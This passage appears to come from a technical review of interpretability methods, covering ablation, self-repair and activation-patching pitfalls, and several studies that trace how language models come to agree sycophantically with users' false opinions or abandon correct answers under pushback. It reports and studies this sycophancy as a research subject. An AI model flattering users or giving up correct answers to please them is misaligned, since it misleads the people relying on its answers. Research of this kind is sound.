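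The account has not yet been shown to cover self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question at one token, and chose later components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task responded linearly, all as counterweights. *The Hydra Effect* had already reported that late MLP layers' opposing effect weakens after an ablation, and described the effects as approximately linear. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence from several doses, which a single deletion can't provide.

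The λ scale also shows how uneven ordinary ablations can be. In the earlier example, h·v was 12 for experts and 10 for novices. In an expert's conversation, m = 11 and Δ = 10 − 12 = −2, so zero ablation gives λ = 22 / −2 = −11. In a novice's conversation, Δ is 2, and the same ablation gives λ = 11. On this scale, the ablation pushes the expert's representation far past the novice value and pushes the novice's equally far away from the expert value. If a later component responds to the dose, the amount of apparent repair will differ between the two conversations. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

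### Ablating heads involved in sycophancy

*Gotta Catch them all* reports ablations of attention heads during sycophantic answers from Gemma-2-9B-it. System prompts told the model to play someone who agrees out of warmth, flatters for social gain, or gives way to avoid conflict. The model then responded to 948 situations involving social pressure. The researchers set heads to zero and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence.

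The paper tests 96 attention heads in six layers. Removing the ten highest-priority heads together had 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output when the model was playing the warm character, 1.6% for the flatterer and 1.7% for the conflict avoider. The paper concludes that the computation is spread across many components, which is plausible. But removing a whole layer also disrupts grammar and everything else the layer does. The low percentages may partly reflect that damage, so they don't measure the heads' share of the sycophancy. Next-token probabilities also don't show whether the finished answer would have flattered the user.

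The paper looks for redundancy by dividing the joint effect of two heads by the sum of their separate effects. It classes pairs with a ratio below 1 as redundant and pairs above 1 as synergistic:

| Heads removed (warm character) | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | Ratio | Paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |

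In an either-or circuit, these labels would be reversed. Removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both has a large one, so the joint effect is far greater than the sum of the individual effects. In the pair labelled redundant, removing both heads had a smaller effect than removing the more important head alone, which must have an effect of at least 0.0095. This looks more like two heads that partly cancel each other.

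Even the ratio of 1.74 doesn't necessarily mean that the heads interact. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the scores. If two independent heads push the scores equally far in the same direction, their combined effect is therefore about four times that of one head, or twice the sum of their separate effects. Independent heads can produce any ratio from about 0 to 2, depending on how their effects line up. Measuring changes in the scores directly would make an either-or circuit easier to detect.

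The effect also depended heavily on which group of heads was removed. For the flatterer, removing the top six heads had an effect of 0.002 and removing the top ten had an effect of 0.052, although the separate effects of the four extra heads add up to only 0.021. An experimenter who stopped at six would have greatly underestimated the effect of removing ten.

### Steering when features are redundant

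In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose steering over ablation because of redundancy. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the character it is speaking as, such as its usual Assistant or a talking dog called Poppy. That character is the speaker, not the user, but the same argument applies to representations of the user.

A sparse autoencoder can split one concept across several features, so the others still represent it after one is ablated. The model can also recover the same information from other tokens. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that Danilov and colleagues associated with it. If they made that association by steering, the check can't show whether other components compensated for the ablated feature or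 the feature doesn't contribute to the behaviour in ordinary use.

Steering without ablation doesn't test whether a feature is necessary, so Danilov and colleagues don't claim that the features they link to immersive role-play are necessary or sufficient. Steering with a negative strength doesn't replace ablation, because it can make a feature's activation negative, which the autoencoder never does.

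Danilov and colleagues also steered strongly, by twice the highest activation they had recorded for each feature, in both directions. They kept a feature if a judge model found a consistent effect in at least two of six groups of outputs. Of 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed the same test, so passing it is weak evidence that a feature has a particular role.

The kind of effect was more informative, because none of the 86 random directions that passed made other characters behave like the Assistant. About 3.5 would have done so at the rate seen for the selected features at the same layers. Without steering, one immersion feature was active in 4% of ordinary Assistant conversations and in 45% to 100% of role-play conversations, depending on the character. This is evidence of natural variation, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes at its natural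 strength.

### Joint ablation

To test necessity despite redundancy, the experimenter has to remove all the routes together. Finding them is difficult because 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, 142,880 groups of three and about 11 trillion groups of ten. Even testing every pair would miss an either-or circuit with three routes, because after any two were removed, the third would still sustain the behaviour.

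A method that needs fewer tests removes the most important head, retests the remaining heads, removes the most important of those, and so on. Finding ten heads this way takes 96 + 95 + … + 87 = 915 tests. A related method that Ahmad and colleagues cite searches for components whose removal matters more once a main group is gone. Both methods can find a backup after removing the route it replaces. But when any one of three routes is enough, the first two removals have no effect, so a step-by-step search has no basis for choosing them.

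The experimenter can avoid that problem by copying each head's value from a child's conversation into an adult's, one at a time, which takes 96 tests. Any head that simplifies the answer on its own belongs on the list, even if other heads can substitute for it. This search misses heads that work only in combination and backup heads that were inactive in the child's conversation, so the step-by-step removals are still useful. The experimenter can then combine the lists from both methods and remove every listed head from the child's conversation.

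If the answer now loses its simple style, the group is necessary for that answer, even if no single head in it is. The experimenter should compare this result with the effect of removing random groups of the same size, and check that the model still answers questions where the user's age is irrelevant. If the answer stays simple, the group may be incomplete, or the model may be simplifying because of something other than the user's age, such as the short words in the question.

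## How activation patching can produce a misleading effect

Copying an attention head's output from a conversation with a child into one with an adult can reveal a causal pathway that ablating one component at a time misses. But patching can also make a component look important when it has no influence on ordinary answers. This happens mainly when the experimenter copies only part of an activation.

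### Patching a whole activation or one direction

Whole-activation patching replaces h with the activation h* from another run, as when experimenters compare prompts with and without a user's opinion. Patching a single direction v changes only the component along v and gives

h + (Δh·v)v, where Δh = h* − h.

If h = (3, 4), h* = (7, 1) and v = (1, 0), patching the whole activation gives (7, 1), and patching only the component along v gives (7, 4). The dose-matched test does the same, but uses an average over experts instead of the value from one run. As with resampling, the copied value may not fit with the rest of the activation.

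### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can produce the expected output through a dormant pathway. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Neuron 1 copies the input, but its value doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 has a strong connection to the output, but its value is always 0. Neuron 3 determines the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter copies values from a run where the input is 5.

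| What the experimenter patches | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect, but patching along the direction of their sum, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, has exactly the same effect as patching neuron 3. The runs differ by Δh = (4, 0, 4), so Δh·v = 4/√2 and the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). This raises neuron 2 from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output because neuron 2 has a weight of 2. The patch therefore uses the difference in neuron 1 between the inputs to change neuron 2, which affects the output. In an ordinary run, neither neuron passes the input on to the output.

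Testing more inputs would not reveal the problem, because patching v gives the other run's output for every pair of inputs.

### Which part of the direction does the work

The same thing can happen in an MLP layer of a transformer. The layer's hidden activation h affects the rest of the model only through a weight matrix W. In GPT-2 Small, W maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes to h in at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the rest of the model.

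Any direction can therefore be split into a part that W ignores and a part that it reads, v = v_null + v_row, with Wv_null = 0. Patching v changes the layer's output by

(Δh·v)Wv = (Δh·v_null)Wv_row + (Δh·v_row)Wv_row.

The first term comes from a difference that has no effect on W's output until the patch writes it into the part of the activation that does. The second term is the effect of a difference that the layer already passes on. In a misleading patch, the first term is large and the second is close to zero.

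Makelov and colleagues derive several checks from this. One is to patch only v_row, rescaled to length 1, which removes the first term. If the effect disappears, it depended on the ignored part. Another is to patch the whole layer, which copies all the differences between the runs together, as they naturally occur. A third is to compare how much the activations on ordinary inputs vary along v_null and along v_row.

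They applied the checks to the name task in GPT-2 Small. After a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that marks whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task.

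The researchers found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching it makes the model answer as if the input had been different. Here, the inputs differed in the order of the names. The score is the right name's logit (the model's output for that name before conversion to a probability) minus the wrong name's. If the score falls by 100%, the model no longer prefers either name.

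| What the experimenters patched | Fall in the score | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, part of the direction that W reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, part of the direction that W ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, part that later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
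| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that W ignores also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a patch can have this kind of effect even if the layer has learned nothing about names.

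The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Every part of the residual stream is used by at least one later component, so the researchers counted as "read" only the 192 dimensions that three of the later heads use to decide where to attend. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because every signal at that token position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

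The checks depend on this bypass. In the three-neuron network, the real signal goes through the patched layer, so the misleading direction passes two of the checks. Patching the whole layer gives an output of 5. Patching only the part of v that the output reads, which is (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling, gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. This second patch has an effect because that part of v includes neuron 3, which carries the signal.

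### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that the next weights ignore, so a good direction may also have a part that those weights ignore.

Their example is neuron 3 itself. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching this vector gives an output of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 would fail the check even though the network actually uses it. The output is low because the vector is short. The effect of a patch grows with the square of the vector's length, which is about 0.45 here, so only 0.45² ≈ 20% of the effect remains. Rescaled to length 1, as the check requires, the vector gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues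 mention that the original code rescales the vectors and expect this to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes the illusion.

Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The score can also fall by about 50% without changing the answer, as it does when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

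Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer, and many other directions could probably do the same.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the dormant pathway is really dormant. The three-neuron network can be described with different axes, using (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and neuron 3. In these terms it computes

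y = x − x + x.

The toy network can also be described as one in which the misleading direction carries x to the output, a second direction cancels it, and neuron 3 carries x again. Both descriptions fit the same weights and give the same outputs. Wu and colleagues regard such alternatives as real facts about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in the toy network, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains two routes that happen to cancel perfectly.

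So the dispute is about whether a route whose effects always cancel out counts as part of the model's computation. It matters less for claims about normal use, because the layer has no net effect on ordinary answers either way. The −8% from patching the whole layer is therefore better evidence about why the model normally chooses "Mary" than the 46.7% from patching the learned direction.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

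Natural activations in the three-neuron network always have the form (x, 0, x). In the patched activation (3, 2, 1), neuron 2 is no longer 0, and this produces the whole effect. Neuron 1 also no longer matches neuron 3, but this makes no difference because the output does not depend on neuron 1.

Grant and colleagues call the first kind of departure harmless and the second pernicious. A change δ is harmless to a later computation ψ if ψ(h + δ) = ψ(h) for every activation h under study. Pernicious departures activate hidden pathways, which may produce the answer the experimenter expected or change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

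Whether a departure from the model's normal activations is harmful depends on the claim. A patch that doesn't change the final answer can still change an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer. If the claim is only that a direction can control the output, a patch that works through a hidden pathway may be acceptable.

Interventions often produce activations that differ from the model's natural ones. Grant and colleagues measured this in three methods: patching with a difference between averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In all three, the changed activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the findings of such studies wrong.

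An initial remedy is to add a term to the DAS training objective that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the patched activations diverge less without lowering accuracy. However, the term reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, so the small amount that remains could still be harmful.

### Planted pathways

In a real model, researchers don't know which patches succeed through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

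a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at 0 on all of these prompts, but an intervention can push u·x above b and activate it. If an intervention produces the expected answer, and the answer flips back when the planted units are switched off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

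The models had to choose verbs that agreed with their subjects, or choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". Some planted pathways used new units, while others pushed either one or 64 existing neurons outside their usual range. The kind that was hardest to detect spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual.

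Liu and Chen first tested whether a patched activation's distance from natural ones could identify these false successes. They scored each distance measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. False successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation switch the decision. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

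Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the patched model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer. It then measures how much the model's preference for that answer falls, divided by the usual size of such a preference. If the preference falls from 6 to 1 and is usually 5, the contribution is (6 − 1)/5 = 1.

| Where the planted pathway shows | AUROC of Hidden-Pathway Contribution |
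|---|---|
| Neurons outside their natural range, all four models | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Only in combinations of neurons, three larger models | 0.39 to 0.70 |

The high scores result partly from the test's setup, because forcing a new unit back to 0 is almost the same as switching it off. The lower scores are more informative about pathways that nobody planted. A variant that first moves later activations towards combinations seen in ordinary runs raised the lower scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it scored 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen, no better than guessing.

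DAS was very likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their range, they supplied more than half of the final preference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, that share of successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. Penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5%, and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes on that task still used planted pathways, even with the penalty.

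In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was DAS with the main directions barred, for which the figure was about 30% on verb agreement in Qwen. These are only suspected false successes, because there is no planted unit to switch off to confirm them, and later layers may compensate when neurons are held in range. The low figure elsewhere is not very reassuring, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the false successes through planted pathways that stayed in range.

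### How the training objective inflates an effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching a trained direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. By the earlier gradient argument, patching a direction v changes the score by about (g·v)(Δh·v). If a set of directions at right angles to each other covers the whole space, their effects add up to g·Δh, the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions together push the score the opposite way.

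Suppose that Δh = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the score by 1, and so does patching (1, 0), the only direction in which the two runs differ. But patching the direction halfway between Δh and g changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out a perpendicular direction with an effect of −0.207. For a single pair of runs, the largest possible effect is

½(g·Δh + |g||Δh|) = ½(1 + √2) ≈ 1.207.

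Training that rewards larger effects will favour this halfway direction, even though it matches the difference between the runs less closely than (1, 0) does. If g is (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching only the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, since the runs differ only in the first number and the output depends only on the second.

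Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the idea on 14 models and 90 tasks. They began at the last activation before the output, where patching everything has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS normally uses cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. With this loss, patching along the direction DAS found had a larger effect than changing the whole input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When training started from the same directions but used a loss that penalised any distance from the true effect, the result was typically within 3% of that effect. The excess at this activation therefore comes mainly from the choice of loss.

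In the six smallest models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, where a location is one part of the sentence at one layer. The differences were mostly small, with a median of 14% of the effect of changing the whole input. Much of the excess came from the DAS patch changing how strongly later tokens attended to the patched position. Holding attention at its original values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-activation patches.

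The excess also depends on the loss's target. A loss that targeted the effect of changing the whole input still produced an excess inside the network, because a single location normally accounts for only part of that effect. Targeting the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location removed most of the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. They patch the whole activation there both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, since its information may matter only in combination, and use the larger contribution. If the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole-activation patch, the excess isn't further evidence that the model uses that place. If the whole-activation patch has no clear effect, the learned direction's effect isn't evidence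 that the model uses that place.

The comparison measures only the size of an effect. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole-vector patch (140.7% versus 123.6%), so an excess doesn't prove that a direction is misleading. A matching effect doesn't prove that a direction is faithful either, because the misleading direction in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as the whole layer.

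### A misleading direction for user expertise

Suppose that an experimenter wants to find where a chatbot represents its user's expertise. Earlier layers write a value r into the residual stream, 1 for novices and 5 for experts, and it travels past an MLP layer to the output. The MLP has two neurons, m₁ and m₂. The first also holds the user's expertise, but nothing reads it. The second is 0 for every user. How technical the answer is depends on

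s = r + 0·m₁ + 2·m₂.

The experimenter pairs novice prompts with expert prompts and trains a direction in the MLP. The aim is for patching along it from the expert's run to make the novice's answer as technical as the expert's. The runs differ by Δm = (4, 0) in this layer, and the gradient of the score is g = (0, 2). The largest possible effect is ½(0 + 2 × 4) = 4, which equals the gap between the two answers' scores, so training gives v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v changes the novice's activation from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the score becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

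The direction v would pass several of the earlier tests. Patching along it works on new pairs of users, and the reverse patch simplifies the answer an expert gets. A probe along v separates novices from experts perfectly, because m₁ separates them perfectly. The patch also stays within the natural range, since it moves the activation along v only as far as the expert's value. Even so, the layer plays no part in how the chatbot treats its users. The natural variation along v comes from m₁, but the patch changes the answer through m₂.

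| What the experimenter copies from the expert's run | Score for the novice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 5 |
| The part of the direction that later layers read, (0, 1) | 1 |
| The part that they ignore, (1, 0) | 1 |
| The whole MLP activation | 1 |
| The value r in the residual stream | 5 |

Patching the whole MLP activation reveals the problem and takes one extra run per pair. Patching only the part that later layers read also reveals it, and copying r shows where the signal travels. Liu and Chen's test would not detect the problem because the residual stream holds 5 after the patch, as it does for a real expert, so all the later neurons stay within their natural range.

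Patching a real layer could also have no overall effect because the effects of two differences between the prompts cancel. For instance, experts might ask longer questions, and the layer might make answers more technical for experts but less technical for long questions. The experimenter can reduce this risk by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated expertise. If patching the whole layer still has no effect on those pairs but patching only the learned direction does, that patch is probably activating a dormant pathway.

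## What the tests have found about sycophantic answers

Patching a whole layer reveals when a direction inside it is misleading, but doesn't show which part of the copied information changed the answer. This is a problem in studies of sycophancy, because adding a user's opinion to a prompt changes several things at once. The studies below show that stated opinions cause false answers, and they trace part of the mechanism, but none isolates a representation of the user.

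### Copying an opinion into another prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open-weight models of similar size multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. One version of each prompt contained only the question. Another added the user's statement "I believe the right answer is" followed by a randomly chosen wrong option. When given this statement, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

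The researchers patched activations between the two versions of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the activation from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion reduced sycophancy, by a reported 36% in Llama. Copying in the opposite direction raised Llama's rate of agreement to 47%. They patched at the layer where the model's predictions for the two prompts differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama.

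Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so only normalisation and the output step follow the patched layer. Copying the last token's activation at that layer amounts to copying the finished answer. The 47% figure fits this explanation because Llama agreed with 46% to 49% of opinions in unpatched prompts where the user also stated their expertise. The patch therefore shows that the last layer determines the answer, which would be true whatever caused the model to agree.

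Patching an earlier layer would be more informative, but replacing the whole activation there still couldn't isolate a user representation. As with the vector built from the script and human prompts, the difference between the two activations combines information about the user, the option that the prompt names, and the answer the model is leaning towards, so the patch measures only their joint effect. Separating them requires a second prompt that names the same option but attributes the opinion to someone else. Wang and colleagues wrote such prompts by replacing "I believe" with "they believe", and found that agreement was 13.6 points higher on average for first-person opinions. A user representation might explain this difference, but their patching experiment compared only prompts with and without an opinion.

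### Whether claimed expertise matters

In other prompts, the users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject. Wang and colleagues report that the stated level of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Llama agreed with 48.7% of the beginners' opinions and 45.8% of the experts'. However, the paper's appendix gives 51.3% for beginners and 58.5% for experts in Pythia, a difference of 7.2 points.

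In several models, expertise mattered more when the opinion belonged to a third person. Llama's agreement rose from 23.9% for beginners to 35.3% for experts, and Qwen's rose from 23.5% to 34.1%. Falcon's fell from 77.0% to 70.6%. The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that these models gave little weight to users' claims about their own expertise.

The paper's explanation is that models do not encode expertise. Its evidence comes from principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which activations vary most. In layer 32 of Llama, the average activations for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997. The average for prompts without an introduction pointed in the opposite direction.

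This result would be likely even if the model encoded expertise. Only three of the four groups of prompts contain an introduction, so whether a prompt has one may account for most of the variation. A smaller difference between beginners and experts could lie in the directions that the analysis discards, or in earlier layers. A probe trained to tell the two apart would be a better test. The third-person results also show that Llama and Qwen can use information about expertise, so they must encode it somewhere.

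### Attention heads that carry a stated opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) added a control that separates the effect of the user's opinion from the effect of a change in the answer. They used science, medicine and engineering questions that Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered correctly when asked plainly, but got wrong after the user stated a false opinion. For each question, they also made a version without an opinion in which the right answer and a wrong one swapped labels. If the right answer moves from D to B, the model's reply should also change from D to B, even though the user hasn't suggested B.

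They copied the last token's activation from the plain prompt into each of the other two, one layer at a time. Let L be the logit of the plain prompt's answer minus the logit of the answer that replaced it. The recovery at a layer is

(L after patching − L before patching) / (L in the plain run − L before patching).

If L is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. In Llama, patching the run with exchanged labels had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer from that layer on. Patching the run with the opinion began to restore the right answer around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

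The researchers then patched individual attention heads. Heads in the later layers had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. Some earlier heads had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes could recover the user's answer, but not the correct answer, from the output of these "opinion heads". In Llama, ablating a small set of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

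The experimenters began each reply for the model with "I believe the answer is (", which repeats the wording of the user's opinion, so these heads might merely copy a letter. But in Llama, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options. Copying words can't explain why the overlap was also eight out of ten when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

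When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four out of ten. Several of the heads specific to this pushback encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress that answer. Ablating only the opinion heads might therefore leave much of this form of sycophancy intact.

The paper also questions Manav Pandey's finding that sycophancy and lying share some heads. Pandey identified these heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. Chen, Ying and colleagues argue that, because the user states an opinion in both cases, the heads probably track whether the opinion is true. The objection is reasonable, but it is inferred from the design of the comparison, not from an experiment on those heads.

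The ablations are good evidence that specific heads carry a stated opinion and contribute to sycophantic answers, but they don't show that the heads represent the user. Every opinion in the main experiments came from the user, so the heads might also carry an answer quoted from a textbook. Ablating them on prompts that quote a textbook would test this.

### Ablating a direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) also studied pushback in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, testing eight Qwen and Llama models on 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user objected by simply doubting it, citing an authority, expressing distress or appealing to what other people think. A "flip" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a "hold" is a right answer that the model keeps.

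For each question that produced both outcomes, the researchers took the average activation at the prompt's last token before flips and subtracted the average before holds. They averaged these differences over questions to get the capitulation direction. A direction passed validation only if it separated flips from holds on questions left out of the fit with an AUROC of at least 0.70 and did clearly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. The direction passed in all three models with more than 3 billion parameters and in none of the five smaller ones.

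The researchers then removed the direction at every layer and counted how many answers flipped on new questions. Qwen-14B passed the preliminary check with a score of 0.720, but they postponed its ablation to save money.

| Model | AUROC | Validation gate | Flip rate without ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
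| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The ablation removed about 27% of the flips in Qwen-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil used the rejected direction in Qwen-1.5B as a negative control and concluded that removing it has no effect. But the interval for that effect includes −4.8 points, so it could be as large as the effect in Qwen-7B. If the two estimates are independent, the reduction was 2.7 points larger in Qwen-7B, with a 95% interval from roughly 8 points larger to 3 points smaller. The control therefore does not show that removing the accepted direction did more than removing the rejected one.

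The control also comes from a different model, so it can't show what would happen if unrelated directions with similar variation were removed from Qwen-7B. That comparison is needed to rule out general disturbance. The Llama result excludes a fall of 4.8 points, but it doesn't support the claim that passing the gate predicts an effect. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest, based on three models, that a direction has to pass by a wide margin for its removal to have an effect.

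The direction may also reflect the wording of the objection, not just capitulation. Each question appeared only once with each type of pushback, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types, and subtracting one from the other also captures that difference. To check this, the researchers built a separate direction for each type. The cosines between these directions were all positive, which suggests a shared component, but in Qwen-7B they were only 0.10 to 0.50.

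Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that a linear direction is causally involved in Qwen-7B's capitulation. Even if better controls confirm this, the direction predicts what the model is about to do, which could depend on its confidence in the answer as much as on anything about the user. The answer flips that remain after ablation are not evidence of a second mechanism, because the paper does not report refitting a probe to check that the ablation erased the information.

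A lower flip rate is not always an improvement. Without ablation, pushback made Qwen-7B abandon 18.3% of its right answers and correct 19.4% of its wrong ones. An ablation that made the model less responsive to pushback could reduce both rates, so a study of sycophancy also needs to measure how often the ablated model corrects its wrong answers.

### The user compared with other sources

A model might adopt a false claim because it is in the prompt, whoever made it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), using GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They varied the source of the claim but not the option it supported.

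The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option. These results are hard to explain if models adopt false claims only to please the user.

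The user had more influence than a friend or stranger without credentials. This difference, like the 13.6-point difference between "I believe" and "they believe", could come from a representation of the user or from a learned response to first-person wording.

*In-context updating* is the researchers' term for the general process by which a model revises its answer in response to information in the prompt. Models that deferred less to users also tended to update less on reliable sources. When given a mixture of helpful and misleading suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score better on a benchmark that measured only sycophancy, but the score would not show that it also updates less on reliable sources such as textbooks.

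### Removing weights that support sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how setting each weight to zero would change the model's loss on them. For a weight w and loss ℓ, the estimated change is −w(∂ℓ/∂w). If w is 0.2 and ∂ℓ/∂w is −3, setting w to zero should raise the loss by 0.6, making the sycophantic answer less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

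Removing the chosen weights, about one in ten million, lowered Llama's rate of giving in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with familiar wording. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model left the rate at 57.4%. The rate also fell with phrasings not used to choose the weights.

The pruned models also became less responsive to textbooks, experts and tools, although none of the 512 examples mentioned these sources. The next table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the answer it supported. An increase of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and one of 3.63 by about 38.

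| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before / after pruning | Qwen, before / after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 / 3.63 | 16.37 / 9.42 |
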